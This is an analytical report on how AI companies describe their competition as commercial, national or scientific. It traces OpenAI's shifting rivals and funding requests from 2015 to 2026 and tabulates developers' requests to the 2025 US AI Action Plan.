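# How AI developers describe their competition: as companies, as countries or as scientists

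## Three descriptions of AI competition and how to test them

AI developers are the companies and institutes that train their own large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind in the United States and Britain, DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power. Their executives describe this competition in three main ways: as a contest between companies, as a contest between countries (nearly always the United States and China), or as a search for knowledge in which some groups reach a result before others. They often mix these descriptions.

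Such a description is a frame, meaning the terms a speaker uses to describe a situation. These terms determine who the rivals are and what counts as winning. Frames matter here because developers ask governments for money, contracts, permits, legal relief and restrictions on others. A legislator has no particular reason to help one company outsell another, but may have a strong reason to help the country stay ahead of a rival. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America remarked in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". This is a reason to examine the national description closely, but not evidence that it is false, since an accurate warning about China would win the same support.

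Three terms recur in these arguments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, though definitions vary between speakers. Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, chip-making equipment or models abroad. The American rules of October 2022, which *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) calls a "decisive shift", were aimed directly at the computing power behind China's most advanced AI. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published so that anyone can download them and run the model.

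### China's 2017 plan and an early warning

In July 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some AI technologies by 2025, and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and a matter of national security. American fears of losing an AI race date from the same year. OpenAI still mentioned the 2030 deadline in its policy papers in 2025.

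The national description also appears explicitly in a Chinese government document, so American companies did not invent it out of nothing. The same document describes AI as a competition between companies and between scientists. In it, the State Council set revenue targets for the core AI industry (150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, a trillion by 2030) and wanted companies to take the lead in choosing technologies. It also wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, counted China's scientific papers, and listed open-source sharing among its principles. It admitted that China lacked major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, He and Heeks's review of 62 academic publications along with policy documents, cites the scholar Zeng's view that Beijing presents AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies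 and intellectuals.

Within months, two Cambridge researchers, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), warned about the language itself in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race to develop AI from those of the race narrative, the claim that such a race is on and that somebody will win it. These dangers included corner-cutting on safety and a higher risk of conflict. They thought the narrative reflected real changes, and gave as examples companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers and states such as China announcing ambitions for global leadership. The word "race" was therefore already used for both commercial and national competition.

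*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) explains how a description could do harm by itself. One country speeds up its investment because it believes it is in a race. The other country reads the extra spending as a sign of aggressive intent and speeds up too, which the first country takes as proof that it was right. The direct evidence for this in AI is still mostly anecdotal. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai complained that the opening line of the new US AI Action Plan, about a race for global dominance, had made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

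The warning also has less force if the rival will race regardless. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) concede something close to this in *Against racing to AGI*. They take no stand on what a country should do if it is certain that its opponent will race no matter what, but they don't think anyone is entitled to that certainty.

### The commercial, national and scientific frames

In the commercial frame, the rivals are other companies, and winning means having the customers, capital, staff and computing power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a pitch deck for investors in which Anthropic wrote that companies that train the best models of 2025 and 2026 "will be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". It is doubtful that a commercial lead can last like that. Arbel and Tokson point out that AI products have few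 network effects (they don't become much more valuable as more people use them), and that the leading developers change places in the rankings from month to month.

This frame calls for ordinary business law, applied neutrally to all competitors. But if developers are business rivals, an agreement between them to slow down or hold back a product looks like a cartel. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter developers from cooperating even where cooperation would reduce the danger.

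Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, used the national frame when he wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", a phrase that Rendall and colleagues quote. In this frame, American developers are on one side and the rival is China. Winning is much less clearly defined than in business. It may mean military supremacy or economic supremacy, which AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. People who want America to win can therefore disagree about whether to export chips. Those who expect a war fought with AI will want to guard the best models and chips closely, even from third countries that might pass them on, while those who think of markets may want to sell them as widely as possible. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI,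 defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack".

The national frame also supports an argument against regulation, which Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that outrunning the adversary is the decisive aim and that rules slow domestic developers down, so a month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring. The argument depends on three further premises: that a lead will last, that regulation slows innovation significantly, and that racing without safeguards leaves the country safer on balance. Abiri rejects all three. Against the first, he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that fell from nine percent to two in thirteen months. One could dispute his evidence on the other two (much of the research on regulation and innovation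 comes from environmental law). But it seems clear that the national frame doesn't settle whether to regulate, because Abiri also argues from national security and concludes that a country needs stronger rules.

Google DeepMind, for example, uses the scientific frame when it says it is guided by "the scientific method" and works to help solve "the biggest challenges facing humanity". In this frame, the rival is another group seeking the same result, or the difficulty of the problem itself. Winning means making the discovery and getting the credit for publishing it first. The policies that fit this frame are research funding, open publication and freedom for scientists to work across borders. Some harms of the US-China rivalry are easiest to see in the scientific frame. Several of the studies in He and Heeks's review find that breaking up joint research between the two countries slows the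 flow of knowledge and lowers the output of both.

Whether the publication of the transformer counts as a success depends on which description is used. Google researchers published this design, the basis of today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google. The paper was a scientific triumph for which the Google researchers got the credit, but publishing it was close to a disaster for Google's business. The result for the United States was mixed, because one American company gained what another had lost, and Chinese laboratories could read the paper too.

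### Incentive, stated incentive and belief

People who dispute whether developers mean what they say often confuse three things. A developer's incentive is what it stands to gain or lose, whether or not anyone mentions it. Its stated incentive is the reason it gives. Its belief is what the people who run it think is true, which outsiders can't observe directly.

Felstead discusses the gap between the first two. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published commitments to safe and beneficial AI, but he notes that they remain private companies with an incentive to beat competitors and gain market share. That is a fair point, but it doesn't address whether their executives believe what they say. Neither does a remark by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, that the merging of economic and security goals under the banner of an arms race "is a critical asset for US AI firms".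 That framing could be an asset to the firms even if every executive believed it.

A person can profit from a belief and still hold it sincerely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that "the free world's very survival is at stake" in AI, and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he launched a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and which Transformer reports now manages more than $1.5 billion. Someone who sincerely believed the essay would have made the same investments as someone who wrote it to advertise the fund, so the fund isn't evidence of his sincerity either way. People also can't always tell whether a belief led them to an investment or the prospect of profit led them to the belief, because they may examine a belief less carefully when they stand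 to gain from it.

Critics of the race narrative disagree about how sincere it is. Some of those in He and Heeks's review think the rhetoric rests partly on genuine belief, while others stress that it can bring lighter regulation and state investment. Transformer, which is highly critical of the narrative, allows for "true believers with legitimate concerns" alongside people chasing contracts.

Developers may sincerely describe their competition as one between countries and still be wrong. During the Cold War, American officials made policy based on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Many people believed in these gaps, but both later proved fictional.

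The evidence that China's government is now leading a race to AGI is weak. The AI+ Initiative, its main plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI, and its five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards it. Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state effort would require. Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. But the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, though with far less money than their American counterparts. China's military is also reorganising around AI-enabled warfare, which is a reason to take the rivalry seriously even if nobody in Beijing is thinking about AGI.

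### Four comparisons

Since belief is out of sight, an outsider has to work from words and conduct. Four comparisons are useful, and each has a weakness.

One test is to compare what the same speaker tells different audiences. In Anthropic's pitch deck for investors, the rivals were other companies. In an essay on export controls for a policy audience, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". The idea that an early lead in AI can become a lasting one appears in both documents, and Amadori and colleagues cite them side by side for it. This seems more like one belief put to two uses than two different stories. Every advocate adapts to the listener, so a change of wording alone proves nothing about sincerity. Contradictory factual claims would be stronger evidence, for example if a company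 told investors that its lead was secure and told a government that the lead was about to vanish. The comparison is most useful when one of the documents is a prospectus, the disclosure a company must file before selling shares to the public, because the company is legally liable for its contents.

Another test is whether a speaker's wording changes over time when the speaker's request does. In 2016 Zuckerberg jogged around Tiananmen Square while his company was courting the Chinese government. In 2018 he warned senators who were considering regulation about falling behind Chinese competitors. The timing fits the view that the China argument appeared when Facebook needed it, but it fits a real change of mind equally well, because China's plan came out between the two dates and gave everyone a reason to reconsider. The comparison works best over short periods in which little besides the request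 has changed. Even then it shows only that the wording depends on the need, since the speaker may have long held the belief but had no occasion to voice it.

Speakers sometimes use the same frame to ask for opposite things. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip sales to China, while the chipmaker Nvidia calls such controls "misguided" and says America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". The national interest alone therefore doesn't explain either request. What each company sells is an obvious possible explanation, but different ideas of winning could explain the disagreement equally well. A person who expects AGI within a few years and a person who expects a long contest for markets could both be patriots and still disagree about chips. At most one of two opposite policies can be best for the country, but supporting the wrong one doesn't show that a company is insincere.

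The remaining comparison looks for statements that go against the speaker's interests. If a chipmaker asked for limits on its own sales, belief would explain the request better than profit. The difficulty is establishing that the speaker is really giving something up. OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". Keeping that promise would be an enormous sacrifice, but OpenAI gave up very little by making it, since it applies only if another project gets close and OpenAI agrees that the project qualifies. A sacrifice can also bring benefits, such as goodwill with regulators, recruits who care about safety, or a rule that hurts competitors more than the company asking for it. A statement that requires a real sacrifice is some evidence of belief, but one that requires little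 or is profitable is not evidence that the speaker doesn't believe it, because people often believe what benefits them.

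## OpenAI: from research nonprofit to national project

OpenAI is the easiest developer to follow over time. It has published statements of purpose since 2015 and made its requests to the American government in public letters, and a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, put the founders' private emails in the court record. Over those eleven years, the rival its leaders talked about most changed from Google to China, and its planned spending grew from a small fraction of $1 billion to $1.4 trillion.

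### 2015 to 2018: Google as the rival

In December 2015 OpenAI (2015) announced itself as a nonprofit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would encourage its researchers to publish, share any patents with the world and collaborate freely with other institutions. Its funders, among them Musk, Sam Altman (now its chief executive) and the investor Peter Thiel, committed a billion dollars, of which OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction in the next few years. The announcement uses the scientific frame almost exclusively and names no competitors.

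At that point OpenAI lacked researchers, and Google could pay them far more. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who investigated Altman for the New Yorker in April 2026, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that the nonprofit form was a powerful recruiting tool, because OpenAI could offer researchers the chance to be "the good guys" in place of a Google salary. By their account, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, turned down $6 million a year at Google. The founders more or less put this pitch into the announcement, where they wrote of their goal and structure: "We hope this is what matters most to the best in the field." Sutskever's choice is decent evidence that he believed the pitch, but it isn't evidence of what Altman believed.

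The founders' emails, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives* on the forum LessWrong, are much more about competition. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI" under Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. In February 2016 Musk wrote to Greg Brockman, another founder, that Google's laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to The Decoder.

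OpenAI's founders worried about the enormous power AGI would give whoever built it, not about Google selling more products. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, and then used the same argument against giving Musk control of OpenAI. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes their objection that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In these exchanges they describe the danger as one person holding too much power, and they don't mention China.

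The public and private versions don't contradict each other, since an organisation can want both to publish science and to beat Google. Their one real difference is over openness. In June 2015 Altman expected the founders to keep discussing "what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't", while the announcement in December encouraged publication without any such reservation. The original announcement may have contained a trace of this doubt. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), posted on the Future of Life Institute's website the same day, reproduces the press release as stating that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". The word "safely" is missing from the version now on OpenAI's own site, so a comparison of OpenAI's statements over time can depend on which copy is used.

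The cost of computing then made the ideal of research without financial obligations hard to maintain. According to a passage from the founders' papers, quoted in the archive, nearly all progress comes from running big experiments quickly, which takes a very large cluster of machines. Earlier, a large cluster had allowed only more experiments, not bigger ones, and a university laboratory could keep up with Google. Musk wrote in one email, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." The nonprofit raised far less. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) gives OpenAI's figures of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. OpenAI published these numbers to defend its move to a for-profit structure against Musk's lawsuit, so it had a reason to stress how little it could raise through donations.

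By 2018, when it published its Charter, OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and to publish less in future for reasons of safety and security. The Charter names no rival company or country. It treats the race itself as the danger, so OpenAI promises in it to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

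Elsewhere in the Charter OpenAI argued that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. By this argument, OpenAI needs more resources whether its rival is a company such as Google or a country such as China.

### The 2017 pitch to intelligence officials

According to Farrow and Marantz's investigation, which Landymore summarises in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*, Altman repeatedly warned American intelligence officials from 2017 on of an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way in China. He said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. When the officials pressed him for a source, he answered, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

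This matters more than a choice of words would, because whether China had a Manhattan Project for AGI is a question of fact. Landymore writes that the official concluded Altman had made it all up, but the quoted words are weaker than that. People say "I've heard things" when they are passing on a rumour, and China's State Council did publish its AI plan in July of that year. However, that plan was a public list of targets for industry and research, not a crash programme to build AGI. The verdict also comes from one unnamed official, and neither Landymore nor Transformer, which also recounts the episode, gives a reply from Altman to this charge.

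In 2017, OpenAI's founders described DeepMind as the threat when they wrote to each other, while Altman described China as the threat when he spoke to people with influence over defence money. Marantz observed that the enemy in Altman's Manhattan Project comparison is China when the subject is national security and Google when it is business. Somebody who worried about both would naturally raise China with intelligence officials, who can do nothing about Google, but that doesn't explain why Altman kept repeating a specific factual claim for which he could name no source.

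### The "countries plan"

In the same year, OpenAI's leaders discussed what employees called the "countries plan". Page Hedley, who advised the company on policy and ethics, had presented ways to avoid an arms race, including an international body for cooperation on AI safety. According to the New Yorker, as relayed in PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*, Brockman instead suggested that the company could make money from the rivalry between major powers, China and Russia among them, possibly by getting their governments to outbid each other.

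Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, described the idea as "a prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding". In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does what is best for itself whatever the others do, and all of them end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Each government would pay for fear of being the only one that hadn't, even if they would all have preferred that nobody paid. Clark added that this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous".

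OpenAI calls the New Yorker's description "ridiculous". It says that nobody took such a plan seriously and that, at most, "ideas were batted around at a high level" about frameworks for cooperation between nations. Marantz told WNYC Studios that the company also said the discussion had been about giving the technology to other countries, not selling it. The New Yorker, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reports that the plan was real and popular with executives, and that they dropped it only after employees talked of quitting. Clark now works for Anthropic, a direct competitor, so his recollection should be treated with some caution. The documents make the account less dependent on memory, though they may show only that executives discussed the idea, not how close they came to acting on it.

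The national frame combines two claims, that countries are competing over AI and that the speaker is on one country's side. If the former employees describe the countries plan accurately, it relied on only the first. That seems inconsistent with what Altman told intelligence officials that year about a Chinese Manhattan Project, since someone who feared such a project would be unlikely to want bids from Beijing. But Brockman proposed the plan and Altman made the pitch to officials, so the two men may have disagreed without either holding inconsistent beliefs.

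### October and November 2025: the tax credit and the "backstop"

Eight years later, OpenAI's needs were far greater. It had committed to spend about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, against annualised revenue of about $20 billion. It had already asked for tax credits and loans in its March 2025 submission to the White House's AI Action Plan. It asked again in the autumn, and the argument over what it wanted lasted about two weeks.

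On 27 October, Chris Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The letter focused on an "electron gap" with China. Lehane wrote that China added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States added 51. He wanted a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year to "fuel American AI dominance".

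Lehane asked the government to extend the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, a 35 percent tax credit that Congress created for chip manufacturing, to AI data centres, AI servers and parts for the electricity grid. This was the request worth most to OpenAI. Separately, he asked for grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans or loan guarantees for American manufacturers, giving as examples suppliers of copper, aluminium, electrical steel, rare earths, chip materials, transformers and cables. He also wanted a strategic reserve of raw materials, faster environmental permits, and a "Classified Stargate" programme in which private capital would help build secure data centres for government AI.

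Lehane also asked for pre-emption, a federal override of state laws, as a reward for developers that work with the government's AI testing centre, CAISI. It would cover state rules on the safety and security of the most advanced models. He did not oppose all oversight, and he asked the government to give CAISI more staff and expertise. But his position was a long way from Altman's in 2015, when Altman wrote in his first email to Musk that their project would "comply with/aggressively support all regulation".

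The China argument supports some of these requests better than others. It gives the government a direct reason to support copper or rare earth producers, whose Chinese competitors Lehane accused of relying on market distortion. His reason for the data-centre tax credit was more ordinary: it would lower the cost of capital and bring in private investment. Although he framed his requests in national terms, he didn't mention China in the paragraph about the tax credit.

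In an interview with the Wall Street Journal on 5 November, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company had to stay ahead technologically, which meant getting the latest chips before the competition, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI walks back statement it wants a government 'backstop'*. To pay for them, she hoped for "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). If the government promises to repay a loan when the borrower can't, lenders charge less interest and will lend a larger share of the purchase price. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, Friar said "Exactly" and added that the government understood AI as almost a national strategic asset and had to think about competition with, for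 example, China.

In a single interview, Friar presented other companies as the rivals when she explained why OpenAI needed the chips, and China, mentioned only in passing, when she explained why the government might help pay. Later that day, she withdrew the request on LinkedIn and made the national argument her main point. She wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that the word had "muddied the point", which was that "American strength in technology" requires both the private sector and government to play their part.

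On 6 November 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there would be no federal bailout for AI. Hours later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025), Altman posted a long statement. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters," he wrote. He added that governments should not pick winners or losers, and that taxpayers should not rescue companies that lose in the market. CIOL's *Let the market decide* (2025) quotes the statement at length, including its exceptions. Altman thought governments might build and own computing capacity, as long as the public benefited. He also acknowledged discussions about loan guarantees for chip factories in the United States, which he considered different from guarantees for private data centres.

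On 7 November, Altman stood by the tax credit. *OpenAI's Altman urges US to expand Chips Act tax credit* (Babu, 2025) reports that he called it "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI" and said rebuilding American industry would help everyone in the sector, including OpenAI.

| Kind of support | Who would receive it | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Wider 35 percent tax credit | Builders of AI data centres, servers and grid parts | Lehane asked for it on 27 October; Altman stood by it on 7 November |
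| Grants, loans and loan guarantees | Suppliers of raw materials, grid equipment and chip inputs | Lehane asked for them on 27 October |
| Loan guarantees for chip factories | Chip manufacturers | Altman acknowledged discussions with the government |
| Guarantee for financing chips | Unclear: OpenAI and its lenders, or chip manufacturers | Friar welcomed the idea on 5 November and withdrew it the same day |
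| Loan guarantees for data centres | OpenAI and its lenders | Altman rejected them on 6 November |
| Computing capacity owned by government | The government | Altman supported the idea on 6 November |

Read literally, Lehane's letter doesn't conflict with Altman's denial. Lehane asked for a tax credit for data centres and guarantees for suppliers, and Altman rejected guarantees for OpenAI's data centres. Friar's remark conflicts with the denial if "chip investment" meant buying chips for OpenAI, the natural reading given that the conversation was about how OpenAI would pay for chips. Altman's exception for chip factories suggests that Friar may have meant investment in factories, but she had withdrawn the remark before he posted.

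The requests are in tension with Altman's principle that the market should decide. Lehane put OpenAI's planned investment at over $400 billion in three years. If all of it qualified for a 35 percent tax credit, the credit would be worth $140 billion to OpenAI and its building partners. Surely only part of it would qualify, but even a fraction of that credit is a great deal of public money. A loan guarantee costs taxpayers nothing if the borrower repays, while a tax credit costs them money even if the investment succeeds. So the guarantee Altman turned down was not obviously more expensive than the credit he asked for. In his favour, a tax credit leaves investors with most of the losses from a failed investment, and competitors could claim it too.

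Senator Elizabeth Warren pursued the matter in two letters. In the first, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025) on 18 November, she wrote that OpenAI had asked for loan guarantees or grants that could prop up its own commercial data centres. This was the weaker letter, because Lehane had asked for that money for suppliers, and OpenAI would have benefited indirectly. In the second, addressed to Altman, Warren (2026) argued more convincingly that his denial covered OpenAI but left room for loans and guarantees to the whole industry, from which OpenAI would gain substantially. *OpenAI faces questions over calls for government support* (The Decoder, 2025) had reported Altman's reply to earlier critics that the proposals were meant for the whole sector. That is true, but it doesn't answer Warren's objection, because aid to everyone who builds data centres most helps the company with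 the largest building plans.

Someone can accept the whole case about China and still reject the subsidy. Warren accepted the national frame, agreeing that leadership in AI is critical to American economic and national security, but she asked why taxpayers should carry the risk while shareholders keep the profit.

### 2026: Congress, partners abroad and investors

OpenAI still says that its mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, shows that a 2024 revision cut a longer text down to that sentence, which does not mention safety. The October letter links the mission to the national frame in its first lines, where Lehane wrote that American leadership in AI "ensures that AI will be built to benefit as many people as possible". With that premise, a company founded to benefit humanity can ask for American dominance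 without changing its goal. Lehane gave no argument for the premise. It might be true, particularly if the alternative is an authoritarian government in the lead, but in 2015 the founders saw an American company as the threat.

OpenAI's stated rival changed from Google to China over the same period that its needs changed. In 2015 it wanted researchers, and opposition to Google attracted them. By 2025 it wanted power lines, permits and cheap capital, for which it had to go to governments. But DeepSeek's R1 model had also shown in January 2025 how close Chinese developers were, and the White House was describing AI as a race for dominance, so almost anyone writing to that office would have used the same language. Comparing OpenAI's statements over time can't show whether its needs or these outside events explain the change. The 2017 pitch counts somewhat against outside events, the more charitable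 explanation, since Altman was using China to ask for money long before any Chinese model competed with OpenAI's.

In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out the promise to assist a rival project, according to Euronews (2026). *Planning for AGI and beyond* had repeated the promise as a sign that OpenAI's structure and incentives favoured a good outcome. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it isn't clear whether the company has withdrawn the promise or just no longer publicises it. Altman wrote in the same month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer is to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. He was publicly expressing the fear of an "AGI dictatorship" found in the 2017 emails. That the fear has lasted nine years is some evidence that he means it, but the remedy is also convenient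 for him, since OpenAI makes its money by distributing AI as widely as it can.

Writing to the leaders of both parties in Congress in May 2026, Lehane (2026) called the most advanced models "strategic assets" that can "shape the balance of global power". He asked the government to secure "strategic compute", a dedicated supply of chips, data centres, energy and technical staff for its own use, and compared this supply to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the country's emergency stock of oil. He argued that models improve within months while computing capacity takes much longer to build, so a government that waits for a new model before acquiring machines will always be late. He cited as a success the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, which could run OpenAI's o3 model for national security research because it already had a suitable supercomputer.

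The letter mentions "adversaries" but, unlike the October letter, never names China. In October Lehane had asked for public support for private building, but in May he asked the government to secure capacity for itself, which is close to what Altman had said in November he would support. The national argument fits this request better, because intelligence agencies do need secure machines for classified work. OpenAI would gain as a supplier of the models that run on them, and perhaps as a builder too, given its earlier "Classified Stargate" proposal. Lehane now used the scientific frame to support the national one. He listed scientific discovery first among the things advanced AI can speed up, with a footnote to an OpenAI result in geometry.

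OpenAI was by then also a military supplier. When the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over limits on the use of Anthropic's models, Altman publicly backed those limits while privately negotiating for the same contract, Marantz told WNYC Studios. Altman could consistently do both if OpenAI meant to insist on the same limits. Even so, two American developers were competing for a Pentagon contract, which shows that describing AI as a contest between countries does little to suspend business rivalry.

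The May letter describes other countries as allies and partners that "build on AI systems grounded in democratic principles", with American support. Foreign governments can read this as an offer of help, and Congress can read it as a way to extend American influence. It is also the opposite of the countries plan, because OpenAI now presents itself as having chosen a side and would supply that side's allies instead of auctioning its technology to both sides.

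The national frame mostly disappears when the subject is how OpenAI will cover its costs. Warren's second letter cites internal forecasts of $30 billion in revenue in 2026 and $200 billion by 2030, and the company's January announcement that it would test advertising in ChatGPT. In his statement of November 2025, Altman listed business customers, consumer devices, robotics and the sale of computing capacity, and argued that having too little computing power was a bigger risk to OpenAI than having too much. This case for investment is based on demand and would be much the same if China had no AI industry. He added that if OpenAI failed, "other companies will continue on doing good work and servicing customers". The remark doesn't contradict Lehane's letters, in which he asks for help for the industry, because a country can need a strong AI industry without needing any particular company in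 it. It is much harder to reconcile with what Altman reportedly told intelligence officials from 2017 on, that OpenAI itself needed billions in public money to keep up with China.

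## What companies asked for in the 2025 US AI Action Plan

OpenAI wrote its announcements and letters at different times and for different readers, so a change in its wording could have several causes. The answers that AI companies sent to the White House in March 2025 are easier to compare. Many developers answered the same question from the same office within a few weeks, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model. When two of them asked for the same thing but gave different reasons, the difference can't be explained by whom they were writing to or what was in the news.

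On 6 February 2025, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a request for information, asking the public what the AI Action Plan should include. President Trump had ordered the plan two weeks earlier. It would define the actions needed to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from hampering private companies, according to *Comments Received in Response to*, the page where NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted the responses. Anyone could respond until 15 March. After removing duplicates and off-topic submissions, the government published 10,068 responses.

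### Six companies, one reader

OpenAI (2025) referred to China 36 times in fifteen pages, counting "China", "Chinese", "PRC" (People's Republic of China) and "CCP" (Chinese Communist Party). Anthropic (2025) did so six times in ten pages. Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) refers to China twice in twelve pages, both times in a passage about patents.

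Two studies quote the submissions of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon: *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), and *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, by Dinesh, a Georgetown University researcher. All six companies asked for faster permits for data centres and their power supply, but their other requests differed. Most wanted changes to the Biden administration's export controls of January 2025, known as the "diffusion rule", which sorted countries into three tiers by how freely they could buy American AI chips.

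| Company | Request | Reason given | References to China in that part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Energy and data centres: tax credits, loans, exemptions from environmental review | Investors will otherwise fund projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party | 2 |
| OpenAI | Procurement: faster security approval, custom models for classified work | Approval takes 12 to 18 months, against one to three in business | 0 |
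| OpenAI | Copyright: protection for training on copyrighted works | Chinese developers will use such works freely | 4 |
| OpenAI | Pre-emption and model testing: relief from state laws for companies that volunteer for federal testing | Differing state laws slow innovation and weaken America's lead | 1 |
| OpenAI | Export controls: more countries in the top tier, a continued ban for China | The world should build on "democratic AI" | 10 |
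| Anthropic | Energy: 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 | Developers may otherwise move abroad | 0 |
| Anthropic | Procurement: AI assistance wherever federal employees process text, images, audio or video | Better public services and stronger national security | 0 |
| Anthropic | Export controls: tighter limits on chips and some model weights | Limits slow adversaries and preserve America's lead | 3 |
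| Anthropic | Model testing: more federal capacity, with compulsory tests if evidence shows critical risks | Models may help people make biological weapons or mount cyberattacks | 2 |
| Google | Energy: reform of permits and transmission | Power is the main limit on new data centres | 0 |
| Google | Procurement: several cloud suppliers, faster approval | Competition and value for taxpayers | 0 |
| Google | Copyright: continued exceptions for training | Scientific and social advances; no lengthy negotiations | 0 |
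| Google | Patents: easier challenges to patents granted in error | Foreign owners could use them to block American companies | 2 |
| Google | Pre-emption: one federal framework for the most advanced models | Fragmented rules slow development | 0 |
| Google | Export controls: a lighter burden on exporters | The rule disadvantages American cloud companies | 0 |
| Google | Model testing: voluntary tests by a company's home government, which other countries accept | Security without duplicate checks | 0 |
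| Meta | Procurement: government use of open models | They allow "secure processing of sensitive data" | Not counted |
| Meta | Pre-emption of state laws | States are creating an "unworkable regulatory environment" | Not counted |
| Meta | Export controls: none on open models | Chinese companies would set the world's standard | Names DeepSeek |
| Microsoft | Procurement: American models for defence and intelligence agencies | Readiness for new threats from adversaries | Names China, with Iran, North Korea and Russia |
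| Microsoft | State laws: less fragmentation | It diverts money from innovation to compliance | Not counted |
| Microsoft | Model testing: proper funding for NIST, the federal standards agency | Measurement and standards help people adopt AI | Not counted |
| Amazon | Energy: investment in generation and transmission | American leadership depends on it | Not counted |
| Amazon | Procurement: AI infrastructure for classified work | Leadership in defence depends on it | Not counted |
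| Amazon | Pre-emption of state laws | Diverging standards are a "substantial risk" for business | Not counted |
| Amazon | Model testing: support for the science of evaluation | National security risks | Not counted |

Of OpenAI's 36 references to China, 19 are in the five-page letter at the front. There Lehane gave one paragraph to each of five proposals and mentioned the PRC in all but the one on export controls, the proposal most directly concerned with China. When he argued for government adoption of AI in the letter, he warned about China's "ambitious targets", but in the detailed proposals on adoption he complained about slow security approvals and never mentioned China. OpenAI therefore made the national argument most strongly in the pages a busy official would read first, and gave quite ordinary reasons for some of its requests in the detailed proposals.

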